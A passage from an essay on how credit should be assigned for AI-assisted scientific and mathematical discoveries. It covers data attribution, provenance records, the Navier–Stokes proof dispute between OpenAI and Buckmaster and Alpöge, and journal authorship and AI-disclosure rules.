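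The best-known method uses influence functions. It calculates how a finished model's numerical settings would shift if one document had counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change a particular output. To estimate the effect of removing the document, the method assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in how much the document counts. It also requires measuring how steeply the model's errors rise as its settings change in different directions, which takes too much computation to do exactly for a large model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to avoid the exact calculation, such as approximating it, tracking the model's changes through training, or retraining many models on random parts of the data.

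By late 2026 researchers were still working out how far to trust these estimates. *DATE-LM* (2025) tests attribution methods on practical tasks, such as finding the training examples behind toxic output or a factual claim. It also tests simple text searches, a useful comparison because an elaborate method adds little if searching for similar words works as well. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses invented facts, which can only come from the documents that state them, so anyone can check whether a method has found the right documents.

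Real training data rarely offer such a clear answer. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests of influence functions on such data did not check whether the highest-scoring documents were related to the behaviour in question. A document might score highly because it shares some other feature with the output, as when a paper about an unrelated enzyme is written in the same style.

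Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a company could understate how much a discovery relied on a particular scientist's work, or the scientist could overstate it.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would have the same weakness as the but-for test. If a thousand papers explain a theorem, removing any one of them makes almost no difference to the model's output, even if it is the paper that first proved the theorem. The methods also estimate influence on particular outputs, whereas a search like the one that found the ART enzyme system involves a very large number of outputs. So data attribution may provide useful evidence that a model learned a fact from a particular source, but that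 is far from enough to divide the credit for a discovery.

### Royalties along a provenance graph

Google DeepMind researchers propose in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that agents could record what they use as they work, so that influence wouldn't have to be estimated afterwards. Whenever an agent retrieved a dataset or built on an earlier hypothesis, the system would add the step to a permanent log. These steps would form a provenance graph, a network that links each result to everything it used. If a finding earned money, software would follow the links and pay a small royalty to each contributor.

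The DeepMind researchers accept that calculating each contributor's exact added value may not be feasible, and that science will need approximate measures instead. One they suggest is PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A dataset would rank highly if many important results depended on it. Payments could also come decades later, which would suit basic research because its value may take that long to become clear.

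A complete log would be useful even if nobody paid royalties, because it would show whom to thank. But it would not show which of the things an agent used made a difference. In the enzyme example, an agent that read all 10,000 depositors' sequences would link to every one of them, whether or not their data mattered. PageRank would probably rank things that everyone uses, such as a standard file format, above the one unusual dataset that made a finding possible. Contributors could also add unnecessary links to their own earlier work. The log would also miss most of what the model had learned in training.

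These problems matter less if royalties are set by contract rather than by measuring each contribution. Two songwriters can agree to split their income equally without working out whose work made the song a hit. An archive and a company could agree on a fee for each use of a dataset, which might be fair to both. The fee would pay the archive for its data but would not establish how much credit the archive deserved for a discovery.

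### Effort, originality and foresight

Even if researchers could measure exactly how much each contribution affected the result, they would still leave out much of what people give credit for. In the first enzyme example, the database might have taken ten years to build and the agent's search ten minutes, but each would still get half the credit because the finding needed both.

The formulas measure originality only indirectly. An original idea is often hard to replace, so the person who had it may get a larger share. But the size of that share depends on who else would have thought of the idea, which nobody can observe. If two people independently have the same idea, each becomes replaceable and gets a smaller share, although neither was less original.

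Chockler and Halpern do offer a way to account for what people knew. They imagine ten marksmen shooting a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility he could have expected to bear before he fired. Credit could be calculated in a similar way. A laboratory that deposited a virus sequence years before anyone found something in it may have been indispensable, but it had almost no reason to expect that particular finding. This would partly capture the idea that someone who was looking for a finding deserves more credit for it than someone whose work happened to help.

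They also suggest giving larger contributions more weight. In their example, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. The porch would have survived without either load, so both people were decisive and even the weighted formula gives each a score of 1, although it seems natural to hold the first person more responsible.

Weights might work better in a different formula, but someone would still have to choose them. Pounds of garbage are easy to compare, but before people could compare a decade of sequencing with one good idea, or either with an agent's 21-hour search, they would have to agree on how much credit each kind of work deserves, which is what they wanted to use the formula to work out.

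## Tracing whose earlier work a finding used

All three views about credit depend on knowing whose earlier work a finding used. Supporters of the distributed-credit view need this to find the people they want to recognise. Someone who thinks an AI system can make discoveries needs to know that the system did not take the answer from an old paper. On the instrument view, the scientist running the system gets the credit, but only if the result was new.

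In *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications asked how anyone can tell a new AI proof from a clever rewording of existing work. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't help, because a correct proof passes whether or not it is new.

### Ten Erdős problems that others had already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, claimed on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marked a problem as open when he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the ten. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician who had also publicised the results, acknowledged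 that the model had found only existing solutions.

The search was still useful, since Bloom had not known about the papers. But credit for the solutions belongs to the people who wrote those papers. Bloom could correct the mistake quickly because GPT-5 had pointed to them. If it had written the same arguments from memory, without references, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

Other companies have made similar errors. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that a recent proof from the startup Axiom Math turned out to be a misrepresented literature search. But an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem that was still open, so AI systems don't only retrieve old answers.

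### Three routes for earlier work

Earlier work can reach an AI system's answer in three ways. The model may have learned from it in training, the system may have read it during the run, or the scientist who did the work may have typed it into a private conversation with one of the AI company's products.

| Route | What would confirm it | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The work is in the training set, and the output repeats a distinctive detail or mistake from it | The company stopped collecting data before the work existed, or a full search of the training set finds no trace of it |
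| Sources read during the run | A log shows an agent opening the work | A complete log shows that no agent opened it, or nobody had yet made it available |
| Private conversations | Records show that staff or agents opened them, or that the company trained on them | Records show that nobody opened them and that the company kept them out of training |

Private conversations can influence an AI system's answer if someone looks them up or if the company trains a model on them. If a company says only that nobody looked them up, it may still have trained on them. Companies may also remove names and other identifying details from conversations before training. This protects privacy, but it leaves a mathematical idea just as useful and makes it harder to find out later whose idea it was.

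A document in the training data may have made no difference to the answer, and data-attribution methods can only estimate whether it did. People can also pass on ideas in conversations that no software log will record. For example, a researcher who hears that a rival has solved a problem learns that it can be solved, and perhaps how.

### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés of Imperial College London had tried it on a question about how genes move between bacteria. His group already had an answer but had not published it.

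The question was about small stretches of DNA that travel from one bacterium to another inside a protein shell. They make their own shell, but they need a tail from a phage to enter a new cell. Biologists had found the same stretches in many species, although a phage can usually infect only a few. Penadés's group had worked out that the DNA takes tails from many different phages, and that each kind of tail lets it into different bacteria. Within two days the co-scientist proposed the same explanation and ranked it first. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google told him it did not.

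Critics pointed out that the system had access to the same group's 2023 paper. In it, the group had already reported that these stretches of DNA make their own shells and steal tails from phages. Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

The co-scientist therefore had to add that the stolen tails came from phages that infect other species. No paper contained that step, but it was a short one. The published paper is enough to explain how the system got close, so we need not suspect that it saw private files. Comparing two days of computing with about ten years of laboratory work is unfair to the scientists, who had to show by experiment that the explanation was true. They had also chosen the question knowing that it had a good answer, and a well-chosen question can reveal part of the answer.

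### Why a match does not prove copying

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases that he and Elinor Barber had examined. Two people or teams had made the same discovery in 179 cases, three in 51 cases, and nine in two cases. He argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. Many apparently single discoveries would have been multiple if other researchers had not dropped the problem after learning that someone else had solved it. Scientists in a field read the same papers and see the same gaps, so they tend to reach the same answers at about the same time.

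Access to someone's work does not prove copying. Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of stealing calculus, and Leibniz had seen some of Newton's unpublished papers in London in 1676. Historians still credit both men with inventing it, partly because Leibniz's dated manuscripts show that he was already using his own methods and notation in 1675.

AI probably makes independent matches between teams' results more common, since two teams that give similar models the same papers and question may well get similar ideas. As in Mestre's dispute with Anthropic, stronger evidence of copying would be a distinctive detail, such as an error or an arbitrary choice of notation, that appears only in one team's private drafts and the other team's result.

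### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The most prominent dispute over provenance concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a blowup, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that blowups never happen in the cases they cover, and proving C or D would show that they can. C and D allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

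On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved C and D. In the proof, a force sets a still fluid moving, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards and stretches thin. The fluid's speed becomes infinite while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI describes the run in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They used an unreleased model to run agents on all the open problems, with separate groups working on the four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

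Other agents tried easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found an Euler blowup with no outside force on the fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents.

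Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who later found the Riemann proof with Claude, had been working on closely related problems for about a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's models, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. Alpöge works at Anthropic, but Buckmaster describes the project as a personal collaboration. Late on 7 September they published three blowup results, including one for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They also believed they had a blowup for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but had not finished checking it.

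Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both teams built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, or "layers", into a single flow that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. By 2023 they had produced an Euler blowup with a rough force. They had yet to find a way to combine the layers while keeping the force smooth, and both AI-assisted teams found one.

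The order of events matters for the dispute, and much of it rests on one side's word.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler blowup | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training the new model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumours and starts the run | OpenAI |
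| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started | OpenAI |
| 6 September | Buckmaster and OpenAI staff discuss the results | Both |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes | Public record |

### What Buckmaster alleged and how OpenAI answered

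Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had taken its research direction from what it heard about his work. Almost nobody else he knew of was trying to solve the problem with a smooth outside force, and he doubted that a model given only the problem statement would choose that approach within days. He says OpenAI first told him the model had been given only the statement, and that he learned during the same conversations that a whole team had been involved.

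He also asked whether the model had been trained on his Codex sessions or could look at them. By his account, OpenAI told him that it did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of public posts about the dispute, quotes him as saying that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

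Buckmaster made a separate complaint about how OpenAI had treated him and Alpöge. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports his allegation that Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" According to Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*, Bubeck apologised for that wording and said he had meant the opposite of a threat. He also said he could not regard Alpöge as an independent academic after learning that the pair had used Anthropic's models. The complaint matters for how the parties shared credit, but it is not evidence that the proof used anyone's private work.

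OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was published, and that nobody accessed the pair's specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. It recognised the pair's priority for the Euler result with an outside force, and said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

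OpenAI also argued that the proofs differ significantly. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a completely different method from the pair's but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models.

### What the evidence supports

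The pair's papers came out two days after the agents had their proof, so the agents could not have read them in the stored copy of the internet. They could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier papers, which were public. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI cites those two in its 166-page proof but did not mention them in its announcement.

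This weakens Buckmaster's argument based on the choice of approach. Versions C and D of the official problem both allow an outside force, so agents told to try every version would have considered using an outside force without a tip. Once they did, the most relevant published work was the work the pair had started from.

Training is harder to rule out. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. Popular AI adds that the opt-out also covers personal Codex sessions. Buckmaster paid OpenAI from his research funds, but that does not show which rule applied to him. He took OpenAI's statement that it began training the model on 28 August as an admission that it had used data from after his discovery. OpenAI could have trained on data it collected months earlier, so the date does not settle whether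 it used later data. A record showing that it stopped collecting user data before 15 August would rule out the model having learned the pair's key step from their sessions, but not some influence from their earlier drafts.

According to eChai Ventures, Alpöge wrote, when he had only begun reading OpenAI's proof, that it looked more like another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had found than like their published work. This observation may be more important, because if nobody else had seen that other proof, a close match in its details would be harder to explain from public papers. The match might still be a coincidence, and Alpöge did not say that OpenAI had copied the proof. An independent mathematician could compare the two proofs, provided Alpöge and Buckmaster can show when they wrote theirs.

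OpenAI says the rumours prompted its whole effort, but it is less clear what they contained. In *A Modest Proposal*, a post on his mathematics and physics blog, Woit (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed them to the internet, but that the earliest online version Woit could find dated from 4 September. Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI traced every version he found back to someone at OpenAI. Those versions got the details wrong, which suggests that at least some people at OpenAI had heard very little about the mathematics.

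Buckmaster's email may also have mattered. He did not name the problem in it, but he is known for his work on fluids, so his name alone was a clue. If the Euler agents started on 1 September, they would have finished on about 3 September, the day he sent the email. OpenAI says the Euler result led it to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Dated prompts would show whether it decided this before anyone on the team had read the email.

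By early December no public evidence had settled whether the pair's Codex sessions had helped train the model. Under the priority convention, OpenAI has priority for Navier–Stokes, and Buckmaster and Alpöge have it for Euler with a smooth outside force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Their claim to credit is the easiest to establish because they had published the method both teams used.

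### Earlier complaints against OpenAI

The mathematician Andreas Thom had already raised similar questions about another OpenAI result. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had found a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that cannot be approximated in a particular way by finite ones. Mathematicians had wondered for 27 years whether one existed. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* says that the decisive step built on methods Thom had published with Gábor Kun, and that Thom and a colleague had been working through the same mathematics with ChatGPT in the months before.

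Thom asked OpenAI whether his conversations had entered the training data and whether the model could see them while it worked. According to Notebookcheck, the OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom now argues that the reply covered only direct access and was too broad. On 29 June he had switched off training on his conversations, but that would not have affected any that OpenAI had already used. As with Navier–Stokes, published work could explain the result, so the overlap does not show that the model learned from his conversations.

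Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made a different complaint in August, about OpenAI's result on packing balls in very high-dimensional spaces. According to Scientific American, he says the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and he considers it plagiarism that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. His complaint is much easier to check than Thom's, because anyone can compare the two papers. If the arguments match, OpenAI should have cited his paper, however the argument got into the proof. The comparison would not settle whether OpenAI left out the citation deliberately, as he alleges.

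### Hundreds or thousands of hidden contributors

Miller and Thom could complain because they recognised their own mathematics. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* raises a broader concern that an AI system's answer may depend on work by hundreds or thousands of people whom nobody can identify. Most of them would not recognise their influence even if they read the answer.

The same paper shows how an answer can mislead even when it has references, with an example of AI search tools citing reports they had produced earlier. Suppose a tool summarises a scientist's paper in a report, which someone then puts online. In a later search, the tool may find the report and cite it instead of the paper. The scientist loses the credit, and the claim now appears to have two sources when it has only one. If the first report contained a mistake, the second would seem to confirm it.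 A reference is therefore useful for provenance only if readers can follow it back to the person who made the measurement or first gave the argument.

### What a sufficient record would contain

Woit proposed requiring mathematicians who use AI agents to explain how they got a result, as experimental scientists do. He wanted OpenAI to state which agents and training data it had used, what prompts it had given the agents and when. An advisory group that OpenAI had consulted about its mathematical results likewise called for companies to release such details. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

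To settle disputes like the one over Navier–Stokes, a record would need to contain:

- every version of the model used, with the date on which the company stopped collecting each kind of training data, including users' conversations
- every prompt, with its date and author, including prompts that another AI system wrote
- every search the agents made and every source they opened, with a saved copy
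- the messages and files that agents passed to one another, including failed attempts
- the decisions people made during the run, such as dropping a problem or favouring one approach
- anything the team had heard about related unpublished work, and when they heard it
- the results of searching the training data for closely related work
- a comparison with the published literature that states which steps are new

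The agents in the Navier–Stokes group produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as 590,000 long novels. Nobody could read all of that, so the record would have to be searchable. An investigator could then search for the point where an agent first proposed using a smooth force, and see what it had read just beforehand.

One of Woit's readers objected that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to explain where their inspiration came from. Woit replied that he wanted mathematicians to understand how these tools get their results, and was not asking for reproducibility. People would also ask a human mathematician where her ideas came from if she had published a proof days after hearing about a rival's progress, and the rival had kept all his drafts on her computer.

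Companies could reasonably refuse to publish the parts of this record that would reveal other customers' conversations or details of unreleased models. But if only the company can see the record, outsiders have to take its word. The Next Web makes this criticism of OpenAI's assurances about user data, which are specific but which outsiders cannot check. An independent examiner could inspect the private parts and publish only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the company had trained on data from a particular account.

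Some of the routes are easier to rule out before a run than to investigate afterwards. In early 2026, for a test called First Proof, 11 mathematicians contributed problems from their own research and posted encrypted solutions, to be unlocked on 13 February. An AI system that solved a problem before then could not have copied the posted solution, although it might have found the same result in an older paper. Researchers who share unpublished ideas with a chatbot could protect themselves similarly by depositing an encrypted, dated copy of each draft with someone independent. The drafts would stay private, and if a company later announced the same result, the researchers could prove what they had known and when.

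## How journals, prizes and patent offices assign credit

Journals have to name authors, patent offices have to name inventors and prize committees have to name winners, whether or not anyone has traced whose work a finding used. Few of these institutions have an official view of what discovery is, but their rules fit some views of credit better than others.

### Who can answer for a paper?

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author, and most publishers follow its guidance. COPE's reasons, quoted by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), are that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

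The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) reaches the same conclusion from its general definition of an author. An author must have done all of these things:

- contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
- helped to draft the paper or revise it critically
- approved the final version
- agreed to be accountable for the work

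An AI agent can do much of what the first two conditions describe, but the ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. It also requires authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper.

These conditions also exclude most data producers from authorship. The biologists who sequenced the virus in which Claude agents found ART acquired essential data, but they did not help write or approve Anthropic's paper. Unlike a language model, which cannot be held accountable, they could have taken responsibility for their data if someone had asked them to join.

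These rules are about authorship, so people with any of the three views about discovery could accept them. But scientists get much of their credit from bylines, so in practice the rules assign credit much as supporters of the instrument view would. In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Caparelli Piochi agrees that AI systems should not be authors but warns that if journals provide no other way to record what an AI system did, researchers can take the credit for it by saying nothing.

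### Three companies and three kinds of byline

Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, reports that the share rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. That month, 6 per cent of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* The true share is probably higher, because some authors hide their use of AI.

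The leading AI companies assign authorship differently. Since May, OpenAI has named only itself as the author of its mathematical results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include 722 papers released in October and produced by a model that OpenAI had not made public. A spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one such paper listed no names because it came from "everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic lists Claude as the author of mathematical results, although only people signed its ART paper. Google DeepMind still uses human names. In October, dozens of its researchers signed a paper in *Science* with academic co-authors.

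The byline on Anthropic's mathematical work fits the AI-discoverer view, and DeepMind's byline follows the journals' rules. OpenAI's byline resembles the distributed-credit view, but it shares credit only among the company's own staff. That credit is also hard for them to use, since a young researcher applying for a job cannot point to her name on the paper.

Fortnow compares OpenAI's byline with the paper on the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The paper's author line says only "ATLAS Collaboration", but nearly 3,000 names appear at the end. He thinks OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model and name someone to handle legal questions. He would not list the mathematicians whose papers the model learned from, because authors normally cite the work they rely on without listing its creators as co-authors.

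COPE's reasons for excluding AI from authorship apply more clearly to Claude than to OpenAI, which can sign a licence and appear in court. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that OpenAI also accepts responsibility for the correctness of its results. But authors have to answer for more than correctness. Stephen Miller complained that OpenAI's sphere-packing result used his argument without citing him, which can happen even when a proof is correct.

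Fortnow thinks a model becomes a tool once a company releases it to the public. Someone who then solves an open problem with it, even with a single prompt, should disclose the model's role but need not add the company as an author. There is a good reason for authorship to depend partly on whether a model has been released, though this seems odd if the model does the same work either way. OpenAI's staff take part in a project when the company runs an unreleased model, but they usually know nothing about a project in which a customer runs a released one.

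Outside the companies, people often sign the paper and credit the model in the text. Scientific American describes two preprints on quantum cryptography, submitted on the same day, that prove the same result. Both credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Neither research team can claim much credit for having the idea first, but both can take responsibility for the proof.

David Holmes, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta Magazine that an author used to be someone who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for it, could answer questions, and expected others to judge her ability by the result. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, separates some of these parts of authorship. A person must take responsibility for each paper, often under the words "Contributed by", and must disclose how much of the text an AI system wrote and how much of the paper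 the contributor understands. These rules would suit Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a person can vouch for it by relying on the computer checks before anyone fully understands it.

### One imagined paper and three ways to record it

Several researchers have proposed records more detailed than a byline or a statement that the authors "used AI".

Suppose Lena and Omar want to store computer files in DNA. Making and reading DNA introduces errors, so they need a code that can recover the file when some letters are wrong. Another laboratory has published measurements of how often each error occurs. Lena and Omar give the measurements to an AI agent, which runs in a free harness that other people wrote, and ask for a more compact code. The agent invents one and proves a lemma, an intermediate result, showing that the code always works if it works in 4,000 particular cases. A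 program checks those cases with exact arithmetic. Omar checks the lemma, and Lena writes the paper.

Caparelli Piochi would classify the AI's contribution at one of four levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | How the paper records it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out computations that people specify | Citation or mention in the methods section |
| Assistant | Suggests or filters options, and people decide | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
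| Collaborator | Proposes hypotheses or designs experiments, and people validate them | Structured statement of the AI's contribution |
| Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish and produces the core findings | Required section on the AI's contribution, and a statement of human accountability |

Lena and Omar's agent is probably a collaborator, because it supplied the main ideas and a person validated them. The paper would identify the system and describe its role, its known limitations and how Omar checked its work. Lena and Omar would each take responsibility for particular parts.

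The levels are easy to understand, but they depend on autonomy, intellectual contribution and the difficulty of following the system's reasoning all increasing together. AlphaFold, Caparelli Piochi's example of a tool, doesn't fit this pattern because it has little autonomy, yet nobody can fully explain how it reaches a prediction. Physical Superintelligence's research system worked with much more autonomy on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but anyone who knows Lean can inspect each step of its proof.

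The second proposal, CRediT-AIR, extends the CRediT list of contributor roles. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* explains that the list has 14 roles, including conceptualisation, software, data curation and supervision. Lena would be credited with conceptualisation and writing, and Omar with validation. CRediT-AIR would also record how much the agent did at each stage and how autonomously it worked.

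The same paper shows why this would be useful. It analyses the CRediT statements of 117,211 papers published in the journal *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the number of researchers taking part in each task fell below its earlier trend, especially in conceptualisation, carrying out the research and writing. AI may have taken over some of this work, but ordinary CRediT statements have no place to record whether it did.

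Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose a third kind of record, for information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data. They divide research into four stages and give each a code. They would classify Lena and Omar's paper like this:

- **Formulation: F-0.** People posed the problem. F-1 would mean that AI had significantly reshaped it, and F-2 that AI had originated it.
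- **Solution: S-2.** The agent worked inside a harness. S-0 would mean a simple prompt, and S-1 a long exchange between a person and a model.
- **Verification: A-1 and N-2.** An author checked the reasoning, and a program checked the 4,000 cases exactly. Tian and Narayanan report the two separately because the cases prove nothing about the code in general if the lemma is wrong.
- **Articulation: T-2.** A person organised and wrote the explanation.

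When different parts of a paper have different origins, its authors would describe the parts separately. They would write that the agent supplied the code and the lemma, and the lemma would still count as the agent's contribution after Omar had checked it. This is more informative than assigning a single level to the whole paper, because a short lemma can be the step that overcomes the main obstacle.

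Tian and Narayanan decline to divide credit by percentage, partly because time, number of steps and originality would give different answers.

All three proposals record the agent's work better than they record the people behind it.

| Contributor | Four-level scheme | CRediT-AIR | Disclosure by component |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Described in a required statement | Amount of work and autonomy at each stage | Named as the source of the code and the lemma |
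| The laboratory that measured the errors | No place for it | Only if its members are authors | Optional, as earlier work that made the result possible |
| The people who wrote the harness | Nothing in the paper, but funders would give credit for such work | Only if they are authors | The harness appears, but its makers need not |
| The people who trained the model | The model's name, and credit from funders | Only if they are authors | No requirement to name them |

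Lena and Omar should still cite the laboratory's dataset and the harness. CRediT has suitable roles for this kind of work, such as data curation and software, but journals use it to describe a paper's own authors. Journals could make a simple improvement by letting authors list outside datasets and programs under the same roles, with the names of the people who made them. Those people would not become authors, but a hiring committee could see what they had contributed.

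Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* quotes a 1988 policy from the team building SLD, a particle detector at Stanford. The policy made every physicist on the team an author on its physics papers, but included the engineers only on the first. A similar rule for AI would make the people who built a new system authors on the first paper that used it, and let later users cite that paper. This would give toolmakers a clear reward without adding thousands of names to every later result.

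### Does a disclosure rule work if people can lie?

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that nobody can enforce a rule requiring proof of human contribution, because nobody can tell from a result whether it was a person's idea or came from 10,000 agents with a one-line prompt. In 2023, researchers proposed hiding statistical watermarks in text that models write, but within months others had shown that rewording removed them. Programs that try to detect AI writing also mislabel honest authors' work, especially when those authors are writing in a second language. Even a perfect watermark would mark only the wording, while scientists get credit for the result, which anyone can restate.

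The paper recommends judging a result by whether it is correct, new and useful, and by what checks it has had. It also recommends that universities and funders stop counting papers. If admitting AI use carried no penalty, researchers would have less reason to hide it.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes another way to keep human credit separate, which is to subtract everything in a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. People would get credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. This partly avoids the enforcement problem, since a committee could test whether a tool can reproduce a lemma without knowing who first proved it.

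The answer under Guo's rule changes with each new model. A lemma that earned its author credit in April could earn none by November. A model might also reproduce the lemma only because the published paper was in its training data. The rule could therefore penalize people for publishing a good idea early, unless committees used only models that predate the paper.

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) for mandatory and detailed disclosure of AI use. He draws on his experience of choosing papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms that received about 50 per cent more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were obviously bad. The others were harder to spot, and one got good scores from experts who had read only its polished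 opening pages. In another case, the authors admitted that they had never read their own paper. They had submitted it to see whether AI-generated work could get past the referees, and planned to train their system on the referees' comments.

SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer says the rule was so vague that it was effectively useless. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help a referee.

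The disclosure rule that failed at SODA was vague and the organisers seldom enforced it, so its failure doesn't show that disclosure rules fail in general. A precise rule would at least give editors something to act on. Journals can't verify most declarations of financial interests either, yet an author who makes a false one risks a correction or a retraction if it is discovered. An author who falsely declared that no AI system had contributed to a proof would run the same risk. Requiring disclosure is less demanding than requiring authors to prove that they had the idea themselves, so *Swarms* and Kretschmer disagree less than they first seem to.

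Honest authors also need to be able to disclose AI use without being penalized for it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that only 1.5 per cent of medical manuscripts disclose the use of language models, and that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they know AI assisted with it. It compares disclosure to registering clinical trials in advance. Researchers at first resented registration as a sign of distrust, but over about a decade it became a mark of good work, largely because leading journals required it.

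Mathematics may be changing faster, since the share of papers that disclose AI contributions rose from 4 per cent to about half in seven months. Some of this increase must come from mathematicians using AI more, so it doesn't measure how much more honest they have become. Colleagues can also press one another to disclose AI use. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking a week of new submissions in two areas of mathematics for AI statements. He then planned to write politely to some of the authors about their responsibility to report their methods properly.

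A record made during the work would be more useful than a statement written afterwards. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. If the agent had persuaded Lena and Omar to ignore a rare kind of error, for example, a note made at the time would let others check whether that was sensible. Such a note would also be harder to fabricate than a later statement.

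### Can an AI system be an inventor?

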